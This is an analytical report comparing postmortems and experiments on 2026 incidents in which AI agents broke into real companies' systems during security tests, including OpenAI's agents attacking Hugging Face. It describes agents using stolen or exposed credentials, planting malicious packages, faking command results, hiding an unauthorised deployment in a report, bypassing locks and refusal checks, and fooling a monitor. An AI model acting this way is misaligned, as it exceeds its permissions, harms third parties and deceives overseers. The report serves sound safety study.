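Wijk and colleagues are the main source for what the agents knew, and they acknowledge the limits of their work. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions covering 26 June to 13 July. This scope excluded the token uses in May, the origins of the behaviour in training and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, so the researchers could not check OpenAI's explanation of why its models behaved as they did.

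OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The researchers paraphrased the rest. They say that, apart from redactions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings.

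Investigators could not query the research model that had carried out most of the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They therefore could not rerun it with a different prompt or without the message board.

There were also about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, for most of the reading. It made errors that they sometimes missed for a while, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers saw no sign that the model had lied to them but could not rule it out.

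When Hugging Face reconstructed the attack, leading commercial models refused to analyse the malicious code because of their safety rules, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The company instead used GLM, a model it could run itself. GLM had not taken part in the attack, but Hugging Face could give it only the agents' actions, not their private reasoning.

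GPT-5.6 Sol's bias probably does not undermine the finding that agents knew they were out of bounds, because a reader that sympathised with the agents would be more likely to miss admissions of this than to invent them. The small sample is a bigger concern. The finding rests on searches of only 10 to 30 transcripts, which is enough to say that many agents knew, but not that 90% of them did.

The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts, at least one command returned a fake result because an agent had interfered with the system that ran it. All the examples the researchers found were small tests, although more skilful tampering would have been harder to find. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the fake results, unless OpenAI means that the logs accurately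 recorded whatever the agent received, fake or not. The tampering is less of a problem for working out what the agents knew, because they altered the results of commands and showed no sign of trying to alter their reasoning.

### The people who left the tokens readable

OpenAI treats the owners of the exposed credentials as third parties. Its report has a section on the owners outside Hugging Face, where OpenAI notes that agents obtained Organization 1's login without breaching that company's systems. OpenAI repeatedly describes the credentials as publicly exposed, which is accurate and also makes clear that its agents did not steal them. But it draws no lesson about the owners' carelessness and asks nothing of them.

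Wijk and colleagues say even less. They mention only that the credentials were exposed on the internet, since none of their seven questions concerned the owners. Elastic's summary of Hugging Face's account starts one step after the tokens, with the malicious dataset.

This departs from the convention of naming the exposed credential as the root cause, and it is mostly an improvement. A user whose token gave access to one account could hardly have foreseen an attack on the whole company. The token owners were also victims. One agent chose a particular person's token to request a restricted dataset because that account looked well established and so seemed more likely to be approved.

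But OpenAI leaves out the owners without explaining how 14 working tokens came to be in a public dataset or who published it. The publisher may have collected text from many places without noticing the tokens, in which case the owners may not have put them there. Hugging Face also had a part in this. It hosted the dataset and had issued the tokens, so it was well placed to find and disable them before an agent found them.

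### How outsiders read the incident

Elastic calls the path of the attack "familiar" and matches each stage to warnings that its products can already give. This analysis strictly follows the security convention and treats the agent like any other intruder. It is useful to a company that wants to protect itself soon, but it gives no reason to ask why the agent broke in.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which the industry body released a month before OpenAI's report, emphasises that no human directed the attack. It also says the model used "stolen credentials" to run code on Hugging Face's systems. That wording doesn't distinguish the user tokens the agents started with, which anyone could read, from the secret credentials they took later. A reader could easily but wrongly conclude that better protection of Hugging Face's secrets would have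 stopped the attack at the start.

In July, VentureBeat interpreted the intrusion as a failure of identity management, meaning control over who holds which credentials and what those credentials permit. OpenAI's chronology partly supports this for both companies. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code in one small part of the system to administrator-level access across several parts in under 13 hours, helped by credentials that led to other credentials. At OpenAI, many agents had shared a single login to Artifactory. Narrower permissions would have slowed the agents at each of these points but would not have changed what they were trying to do. The agents had found several unknown flaws in a week and might have found more.

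IANS, a research firm that advises security teams, saw a failure of incident response, and the advice of 27 June is the best evidence for that view. CyberScoop reported OpenAI's conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security. The two readings overlap, because the responders in June faced an alignment problem. They could see agents using a package store to communicate with one another and explore the network. But they had found this through a security alert, and OpenAI had no settled procedure for deciding whether such behaviour was a reason to stop a test. OpenAI now says that such behaviour does not always fit its older categories of safety and security incident, and it plans to specify which safety and security staff must respond to it and who can halt the work.

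## Other disclosures by AI companies, and a comparison of all the reports

Two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases, and it found several. By September, Meta and Google had also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during security tests, and OpenAI had reported more cases of its own. Most of these tests ran in environments built by Irregular, a firm that AI companies hire to measure how well their models can hack. The AI companies had expected those environments to be cut off from the internet, but the environments were connected to it, so most of the reports attribute the incidents to a misconfigured evaluation.

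### How the agents got in

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, covers three incidents that the company found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In September, Anthropic added a fourth, which its first search had missed. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to retrieve hidden data from a simulated company. The agents were told in their prompts that they had no internet access.

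- Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the data. It came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and broke in through flaws in that company's systems. Once inside, it took credentials, downloaded user records and deleted an account. Four separate runs attacked the same company.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the hidden code sent back credentials that the agent used to enter the company's live database.
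- An unreleased research model lost its target when the test machine shut down on schedule. It scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application, partly with credentials that it read on an exposed debugging page.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into an outside machine in January, found a file listing a password, and used the password to take control of the system as an administrator.

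Only the last two involved a credential that somebody had left readable. In the Mythos 5 case the agent stole the credentials, but Anthropic's later wording makes them sound exposed. In July it wrote that the agent had managed to "exfiltrate" the security company's credentials, but in September it wrote that the company's scanner had "leaked" them.

In a 4 August post, OpenAI (2026) described another break-in during an Irregular test. Its model exploited a basic flaw in a real website that shared a name with the fictional target, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. OpenAI does not say where the model found the credentials.

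Meta confirmed its case the next day. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and said that the model, Muse Spark, had "exploited a security vulnerability". The quoted statement doesn't mention a credential, so the case is relevant here only for how Meta assigned blame. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) cites an unnamed source who said the model had also changed the other company's internal systems. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) calls Meta's statement "very brief and vague".

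Google's cases are closer to the subject of this report because two of them involved exposed credentials. *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, in The Business Times, reports that Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May during a test by Irregular. One company had the same name as the test's fictional target, and Gemini guessed a password. In the other two cases, Gemini searched the web for that name, found public code repositories containing other companies' credentials, and used them. The shared name explains how Gemini came to the first company, but it explains much less well why Gemini used credentials that belonged to others.

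Google confirmed all this only in September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal. It had seen no need to announce the breaches because the model stopped each time. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google compared them to a bug bounty, in which researchers look for weaknesses and report them. But companies normally invite researchers to do this. Gemini also stopped only after it had used the passwords, which limited the damage but did not prevent the unauthorised access.

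### Irregular's own account

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the public disclosures all go back to one evaluation scenario, which tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data. Irregular's engineers invented a company name and checked it, but missed a little-known website that already used it. The agents had the simulated target's internal addresses, and in the vast majority of runs they stayed inside the simulation. In a handful of runs they attacked the real site, and one agent moved on to another site with a similar name, where it found publicly posted credentials.

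Irregular attributes most of the problems to "internet access controls". It argues that some tests need the internet to be realistic, but does not say who decided to give this environment access. The Record noted that the post added nothing to earlier disclosures and gave no total number of incidents.

The companies also describe the error differently. Meta attributes it to Irregular alone. Anthropic wrote of a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", which suggests that the two had never agreed on the right setting. If so, correcting the setting would fix only that test, and the companies would also need a better way to agree on settings for future tests. Irregular now promises such an improvement.

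### Cases outside Irregular's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in late July without any misconfiguration. It had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. According to its report, quoted in Willison (2026), the institute found 19 instances of unsanctioned action across 122 attempts at two exercises. In the worst instance, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it.

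In one of the others, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reused an exposed credential, an access token that another developer's agent had left publicly readable. Postmortems usually attribute such carelessness to an employee, but here an agent exposed the token.

In June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to the journalist Victoria Kim, whom Willison quotes, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had since added monitoring so that staff could stop training if a model used the internet improperly. His reported remark doesn't cover how the agent got in, so we can't tell from it whether exposed credentials were involved.

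In October, the New York Times reported that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. The agents used a form on the department's public website, so this case involved no exposed credential.

### What a misconfigured evaluation explains

The misconfiguration was a real cause. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated, and nothing in the evidence contradicts this. Blaming a setting on the side that was running the agent, as these reports do, is also fairer to the victims than a conventional postmortem, which might have blamed the weak password or the exposed debugging page.

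But the explanation has the same gap as the one it replaces, because an open connection does not explain why the agent attacked.

Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Agents usually stayed inside the simulation even in the scenario with the open connection, so the connection can't explain why a few of them left. They may have left partly because they were stuck. Three of Anthropic's four incidents began after the agent failed to find the data or lost its target.

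In the AISI tests, agents were deliberately given internet access and still went beyond what the testers had authorised, so a misconfigured connection cannot be the general explanation for this behaviour. OpenAI reports that the institute named another possible contributing cause, which was that it had told the agents which networks to attack but not what they could do on the open internet.

Irregular also argues that its incident shows nothing notable about any particular model, because the real website was so insecure that most leading models could have broken into it. This argument has the same weakness as Amazon's about "any developer tool", since models that are equally able to break in may differ in how often they do. In an Anthropic simulation with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. Those rates are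 probably higher than in real use, since the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour, but the difference between the models is large.

### Whether the agents thought it was a simulation

The companies' best reply is that the agents did not know they were attacking anybody. In July Anthropic argued that its models had concluded, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were part of the exercise. The prompt instructed them to break in and falsely stated that they had no internet access. Realistic targets are also normal in such tests. Google says much the same about Gemini.

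If the reply is right, the agent sincerely believed its target was fake, so it was not making the informed choice that Hart and Honoré's rule requires. That false belief would also have come from the operator's prompt.

Anthropic tested the reply by rerunning its models from points in the original logs with altered evidence. The results differ from model to model.

Opus 4.7 thought its target was real, not simulated. When asked during the attack, it said the company was real 89% of the time, but it also said 75% of the time that it was authorised. It seems to have assumed that the company had agreed to take part. In reruns, it took some action against the site about 69% of the time. Evidence that the business was real made almost no difference, but a notice on the site forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, and a prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. The operator could have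 given that instruction, and its absence was probably a but-for cause of this model's actions.

The early Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings a simulation either. It had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so failed because of an error in Anthropic's harness. It tried seven more times. Because the operator's software blocked this alternative, an investigator can infer less about the agent's training from its behaviour, though the agent could still have done nothing.

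The research model concluded that it was in a sealed copy of the internet after testing the question at length. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name. In July Anthropic treated this stop as an encouraging sign that newer models respond better, but when Anthropic reran the model from that point, the model backed off in only 5.5% of runs. In another test, Anthropic added an instruction that let the model end a broken task without penalty, and the model always gave up within four turns of losing its target.

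Mythos 5's behavior is the hardest to excuse. Its reasoning repeatedly called the environment simulated, and during the attack it clearly judged only about 1% of the results to be signs of a real system. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result on its own, they judged 79% to be signs of a real system. In reruns from the point where the model committed to publishing the package, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead about 45% of the time regardless.

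Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from publishing the package by that route. This is partly good news, since the model would not knowingly attack a real target that way. But it was willing to go ahead when it was unsure whether the target was real. A model that thinks there is a fair chance that a target is real should not attack it, even if it sincerely expects the target to be simulated. So even if Mythos 5 did believe it was in a simulation, that would not fully explain its conduct.

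These experiments have limits. Anthropic reran each model from the middle of an attack, so the model's earlier actions may have made it more likely to continue, and used other models to grade many of the answers. Anthropic was also investigating its own product, although most of the findings were unfavorable to the company. METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, has agreed to examine all four incidents.

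### How Anthropic changed its explanation

Anthropic gave three explanations of largely the same events in about six weeks. In July it called the events "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, blamed operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September Anthropic called the configuration error the "proximate cause" and the models' misaligned behaviour a "second failure".

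"Proximate" is an odd word for the configuration error, because the agent's decisions came between the open connection and the break-in. Still, the September version records both causes, which the July version largely did not.

Anthropic says it made the change because it had inferred what its models believed from what they wrote, and it now thinks that this did not justify such strong claims. One of its automated monitors also relied too heavily on what a model wrote. Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake, so it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed.

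A letter from the office of US Representative Casar had already pressed Anthropic on this point. It noted that, by the company's own account, Mythos 5 had recognised what publishing the package would mean in the real world and then convinced itself otherwise.

The September assessment also identifies a possible cause in training, which nobody had reason to look for after the July explanation. Anthropic had built training exercises that set an impossible task and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and one without, and released the one without because employees found it more usable. Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake. A test version trained with more of them averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a ten-point scale where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic has not found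 a definitive root cause, and this comparison doesn't prove that the exercises would have prevented the attack. But no other company's report traces an agent's behaviour to such a specific decision by its developer.

### The reports side by side

The table covers the main reports on each case, including the deletions at PocketOS and Amazon and the attack on Hugging Face. "Containment" includes any technical limit on what an agent can reach or do.

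| Case and author | Author's stake | How the agent got access | Cause named first | Other factors conceded | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS: Crane | Ran the agent and owned the key | Exposed token | Cursor's and Railway's safeguards | PocketOS had stored the token | Demanded of suppliers: credential, containment |
| PocketOS: Railway | Service provider | Exposed token | Customer's agent with a broad token | Deletion without delay; token screens | Credential, containment |
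| Kiro: Amazon | Made and ran the agent | Granted permissions | User error (misconfigured role) | None | Containment (peer review) |
| Hugging Face: its own account | Victim and service provider | Malicious dataset, then stolen credentials | Flaws in its data pipeline | None recorded here | Credential, containment |
| Hugging Face: OpenAI | Trained and ran the agents | Exposed tokens, software flaws, stolen credentials | Failures of security and alignment | Missed warnings; faulty training rewards | Credential, containment, monitoring |
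| Hugging Face: Wijk and colleagues | Outsiders, on terms agreed with OpenAI | As above | Agents' interest in the grader | Limits of their own inquiry | None of their own to adopt |
| Irregular tests, July: Anthropic | Trained and ran the agents | Software flaws, weak passwords, stolen and exposed credentials | Misconfigured evaluation | Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour | Containment, monitoring, some training |
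| Irregular tests, September: Anthropic | Same | Same, plus a password in a file | Configuration error, then misalignment | Removed training exercises; broken exit command | Containment, monitoring, training |
| Irregular test: OpenAI | Trained the model; Irregular's customer | Basic flaw, then found credentials | Misconfigured evaluation | Shared name; more capable models | Containment and monitoring under review |
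| AISI test: OpenAI | Trained one of the models | Exposed token, in one instance | Test set-up combined with model capability | No rules for internet use | Containment; wider review |
| Irregular test: Meta, quoted by Willison | Trained the model; Irregular's customer | Software flaw | Misconfiguration by Irregular | None quoted | None quoted |
| Irregular tests: Google, quoted by The Business Times | Trained the model; Irregular's customer | Guessed password; exposed credentials | Unintended internet access and a shared name | Importance of training | Changes to Irregular's testing |
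| Irregular tests: Irregular | Built the tests; sells to AI companies | Software flaws; exposed credentials | Internet access controls | Shared name; weak log monitoring | Containment, monitoring |
| Medicare: Kwon, quoted by Willison | Executive at the developer | Not specified | None quoted | None quoted | Monitoring |

None of these reports names an exposed credential as the first cause, although agents used one in at least half a dozen of the incidents. Railway's comes closest, citing its broad token. The omission is surprising because security practice firmly favours that explanation. The likely reason is that most of the people who left the keys readable wrote nothing. If one of the companies whose passwords Gemini found published a postmortem, it would probably begin with the password. Crane is the exception, since he owned an exposed key and wrote about the incident, but blamed his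 suppliers.

Companies often announce remedies broader than the cause they identify, as Amazon did with peer review. In its July post, Anthropic blamed operations but also promised more training to address Mythos 5's conduct. Google's vice-president of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said that the breaches "highlight the importance of training powerful AI models to act responsibly". Yet ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google denied its model had acted against its training, and TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* reports that the change Google described was to Irregular's testing.

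All four AI companies can retrain their models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic named the models' behaviour as a cause, so Rasmussen's stop rule only partly predicts these reports. Both companies published long studies of why their agents acted this way, and Anthropic changed its explanation after publishing its study. A company that ends its investigation at the sandbox may never collect the evidence that would reveal a fault in training.

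Some of Anthropic's new rules for testers are meant to influence the agent's decision without retraining the model. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that a task is solvable and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the sandbox turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and could lead the agent to misread what it finds.

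However, instructions may become less effective after a few turns. Anthropic reran the attack and reminded Mythos 5 partway through that only the named targets were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

Containment does not have this weakness, and it is the right first fix for a test that should never have reached the internet. But it helps less with deployed agents, which often need access to real systems to be useful. PocketOS's coding agent, for example, could not have done its job if it had been cut off from every important system.

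## Experiments that change the agent's instructions or surroundings

A log records what an agent did in one run, so researchers have to run the agent again to find out what it would have done under different conditions. They can leave the exposed key where it is, change one other thing, such as a sentence in the instructions, and count how often the agent still uses the key. Anthropic reran its own incidents this way.

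Agents behave somewhat randomly, so a single rerun proves little. Suppose the museum runs its agent 200 times on a copy of the ticket website, with the old key in the shared folder, and adds the sentence "Use only the login you were given" to its instructions in half of the runs. If the agent uses the key in 40 of the 100 runs without the sentence and in 2 of the 100 with it, the missing sentence explains most of the misuse. If the counts are 40 and 38, the cause is probably something else, perhaps the model's training.

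### Keys planted for an agent to find

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tested agents in conditions close to ordinary office work. Lim and Neo took 100 real sessions in which people had worked with coding agents, cut each one off partway, and had another AI model continue it by playing both the user and the computer. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to publish its changes, the server rejects the agent's credential, and a colleague's working credential sits in a nearby file. They tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The agent misused the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of the 100 sessions, depending on the model, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so most often.

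So a failed login and a readable key are usually not enough to produce the misuse. But if the same rate held at a company whose agents met this situation a thousand times a month, they would use somebody else's key 10 to 60 times a month.

In another scenario, the agent had to edit a locked file. Lim and Neo also ran this scenario with an explicit ban on bypassing the lock in the project's instruction file. GPT-5.6 Terra, which had bypassed the lock most often without the ban, never did so with it, and neither did DeepSeek V4 Pro. Kimi K3 continued to bypass the lock. An operator running GPT-5.6 Terra or DeepSeek V4 Pro could fairly name the missing ban as a cause and fix it by adding a sentence to the instruction file. An operator running Kimi K3 would need a fix from Moonshot or a lock that the agent cannot undo. A ban on using found keys might work better or worse than a ban on unlocking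 files.

In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave agents a database account with restricted permissions and planted an administrator's credential where it was harder to find, in a table of application settings. Over 4,032 trials, agents saw the credential in 106 and used it in 24, mostly to make a change that their own account did not permit. One small model, Qwen3.5-9B, used it in 20 of those 24 trials.

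Agents used the key in 0.6% of all trials and in 23% of the trials in which they saw it. The first figure is more useful to a company assessing its risk, but an investigator needs the second because by the time there is an incident, the agent has already found the key.

Kaya and colleagues also designed one task specifically to test this behaviour. It asked the agent to delete some unused data, which the agent's account did not permit. In 288 trials no agent found the planted credential, so the test couldn't measure how often agents would use it. But in 127 of those trials the agents guessed at administrator logins instead, and the databases refused every guess. Agents therefore tried to get more access in 44% of trials without having found an exposed key, which is hard to explain if the key is the whole root cause.

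These models were much smaller than the ones in the 2026 incidents, and the researchers decided to count the 24 uses only after the main results were in. Still, the study reveals a drawback of the standard security advice to give an agent the narrowest permissions its job requires. Kaya and colleagues' agents mostly read the stronger credential after the database had refused them something. Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do directly, but they also create more of the obstacles that prompt it to look for other credentials, so narrowing an agent's account is not enough if the agent can still read a stronger key.

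Agents don't always follow written rules about credentials. *The Agent Knew* (2026) describes a test episode in which an operations agent's standing instructions told it to use only credentials issued to it for the current task, and to get approval before acting on live systems. The agent, running Meta's Muse Glimmer, carried out an unauthorised deployment anyway and hid this in the report it wrote afterwards. When the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to favour honesty, the rewritten report, though garbled, disclosed the deployment and its conflict with the rules. A single episode can't show how often this happens, but an investigator who relied on the agent's first report would have missed the breach.

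### Telling the agent where to stop

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the cleanest test of an instruction, which the UK institute AISI ran on GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026. AISI simulated difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. AI models stood in for all the outside systems, so Astra could not harm anyone.

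When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%), including some in which it tried to get harmful code into a public software project. When AISI changed only the wording of the instructions, to rule out the internet more explicitly, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

For nearly all of those runs, then, the missing wording was a but-for cause, and an operator could have supplied it. Astra's chain of thought makes it less likely that it had misunderstood its task. In a group of runs that AISI had selected as more likely to go out of bounds, Astra considered the limits of its task every time and still often went beyond them. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages, in some cases after recognising that they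 were automated.

Astra seems to treat the absence of a ban as permission. OpenAI describes the same habit in its coding agents, which misbehave partly by "assuming that actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". The habit is a particular problem with exposed keys, because nobody writes an instruction about a key they have forgotten. An operator can add a general rule like the museum's sentence, but if the habit is common, every operator who leaves the rule out has the same problem. It would then be more efficient for the developer to train agents to leave a credential alone unless they have a reason to think it is meant for them.

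OpenAI found an even larger effect in what it calls preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face intrusion. It measured how often a model compromised systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym, the hacking test from which the intrusion began. OpenAI compared the light, generic instructions it uses to test research models with the harness and system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's request) from its products. Using the product harness and prompt could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. One passage of OpenAI's report attributes this drop to the ChatGPT harness, and another to the harness of Codex, its coding agent.

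If the result holds, the operator, which in July was OpenAI, had the most powerful remedy. But the comparison changed the harness and the prompt together, so we can't tell whether the prompt made the model less inclined to attack or the harness gave it fewer opportunities. OpenAI can use both without knowing which mattered, but a company that copies the prompt into its own harness needs to know. So does an investigator who wants to say whether the agent's behaviour changed or only its results.

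OpenAI also ran "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky commands before they take effect, on records from the intrusion. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This doesn't measure how inclined the agent is to get around a refusal, which OpenAI later tested separately by starting GPT-5.6 Sol from the moment auto-review had refused a command. At maximum reasoning effort, the model tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, usually by retrying something very similar.

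### Comparing an instruction with a change of model

In another of OpenAI's tests, agents did office work involving email, purchases and project management. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous and the permissions deliberately complicated, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran each model with and without a policy stating when to stop and ask the user. The figures are the percentage of misaligned outcomes, such as an unauthorised purchase or a leak of data.

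| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Starting from Sol without the policy, adding the policy lowers the failure rate by 10.8 percentage points, and replacing the model lowers it by 15.4. These reductions total 26.2 points, more than the 18.8 there were to remove, because either change alone would have prevented many of the failures. As with Kiro and its permissions, someone writing a postmortem could truthfully name either the missing policy or the model as the cause.

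However, this test provides little evidence about found keys, because the rates in its nearest category, "circumventing restrictions", were only 0.4% for Sol and 0.0% for Astra without the policy.

### Tasks that nobody could solve

Some of the best evidence about the July intrusion concerns the task designer, who is easy to overlook in an argument between the key's owner and the model's developer. ExploitGym contains 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved in OpenAI's tests. These unsolved tasks make up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. If agents attempted all the tasks about equally often, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

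OpenAI did not set this up as an experiment, and the unsolved tasks may differ in other ways. For example, they keep an agent busy for longer, which gives it more time to find the board. Still, the same models worked on both kinds of task, and a difference this large is hard to explain by anything except being stuck. A task designer can remove this cause by checking that each task is solvable, as Anthropic now asks its testers to do. This would help less outside testing, because nobody can guarantee that a company's everyday jobs are all possible. PocketOS's agent, for instance, ran into an ordinary credential mismatch.

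AISI's 122 runs in July included an accidental comparison of the same kind. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI misconfigured the prompt in a number of runs, which led the agent to believe wrongly that the task had no solution within the rules. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. But it found that some agents broke them even when they had all the instructions needed to solve the task as intended, so the faulty prompt cannot be the full explanation.

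The same runs also allow a rough comparison between models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, overstepping in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models did not overstep in any of their 44 runs. Every model had open internet access, so that access cannot explain why Mythos 5 overstepped so much more than the rest.

However, the nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub inviting others to collaborate and reuse the accounts it had made, and later agents found and used them. If the later agents would not have thought of this on their own, the total of nine partly counts the same event more than once.

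### Longer runs and later training

OpenAI varied how much reasoning its agents could do on each ExploitGym task, in some cases allowing far more than its products do. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and eventually join the message board. An operator sets this limit and could lower it.

Longer runs can look more dangerous even if agents don't become more reckless as they go on. If an agent has a constant 1% chance of probing at each step, the chance that it has probed at least once after n steps is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% after 10 steps and 63% after 100. OpenAI reports that agents often turned to more out-of-bounds methods over time, which suggests that the chance per step rises too. But if the chance is constant, ten short runs are about as risky as one run ten times as long, so limiting the length of each run achieves little unless the operator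 also limits the total number of steps.

The evidence about the developer's role is weaker. Besides the rise in probing during training, OpenAI measured unauthorised messages between agents in one of the research model's training runs. The overall rate of these messages stayed about the same, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

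These trends point to training, but a model changes in many ways during training. It also becomes more capable, so it will find routes that an earlier version would have missed. Only retraining without the faulty rewards would separate their effect from that of greater capability, and OpenAI does not report having done this. Anthropic's comparison of versions of Mythos 5 comes closer because it varied specific training exercises.

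### The same models in different tests

Comparing models on identical tasks is another way to hold the surroundings fixed. OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second copy of the flag in the systems around the test, where an agent could get it only by breaking into something outside its task. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on these decoys in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, puts Sol's attack rate at 48% in what appears to be the same test.

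OpenAI writes that it did not build training exercises to match this test, but that it penalises cheating and unauthorised actions elsewhere. If so, the developer can change this tendency substantially within one release.

Astra did less well in AISI's simulated exercises, where it attacked outside targets in 12% of runs when its instructions did not mention the internet. "The model's disposition" may therefore be several dispositions, since a model can learn not to tamper with a test's own systems without learning not to attack outside targets.

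Results on found credentials suggest the same thing. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with each model and used a monitor to flag bad behaviour. The monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times, but it flagged Astra more often for searching for credentials. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra looked inside a running service's settings, found the service's secret token, and used it to read messages on Slack, the workplace chat program. Nothing in the conversation explicitly gave Astra permission to take the token.

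A company that switches to a newer, generally better-behaved model after an incident should therefore test specifically how that model handles exposed keys.

Part of Astra's improvement may also come from noticing that it was being tested. Its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is only partly reassuring, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

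In AISI's simulated exercises, the bias could run in the opposite direction. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that they are, the exercises provide much weaker evidence about how it would treat real systems. AISI was still investigating whether this was the case. It notes that other companies' models had wrongly concluded that parts of their environment were simulated before attacking real targets, so a model that attacks only when it believes its surroundings are simulated could still endanger real systems.

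Lim and Neo partly address the problem of realism by continuing real sessions. When a judge model compared transcripts with real ones, it picked the continued sessions as more realistic 42% of the time, about the same as the original sessions (43%) and more often than scenarios written from scratch (29%). No agent stated outright that it was being tested in any of the 900 audits, although five were ambiguous.

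### Telling a violation from a mistake

Even if an experiment shows that a change in wording stops an agent from using a key, it may not show whether the agent had known it shouldn't use the key. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls investigations of this question "model forensics". It counts a harmful act as misalignment if the system knew the act went against the user's intent and did it anyway, and as a mistake if the system did not realise it was causing harm. The remedy depends on which it was. A filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough for a confused model, but a model that intends to take a forbidden action will look for a way around the filter.

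The post describes an investigation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from Moonshot. The researchers asked it to add an automatic check to a software library and commit its work, meaning save it to the project's official history. The library already contained many errors that the check detects, so the check blocked the commit. The model could either fix all the errors or break its instructions by using a workaround. It used a workaround in 13% of runs, sometimes after writing that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

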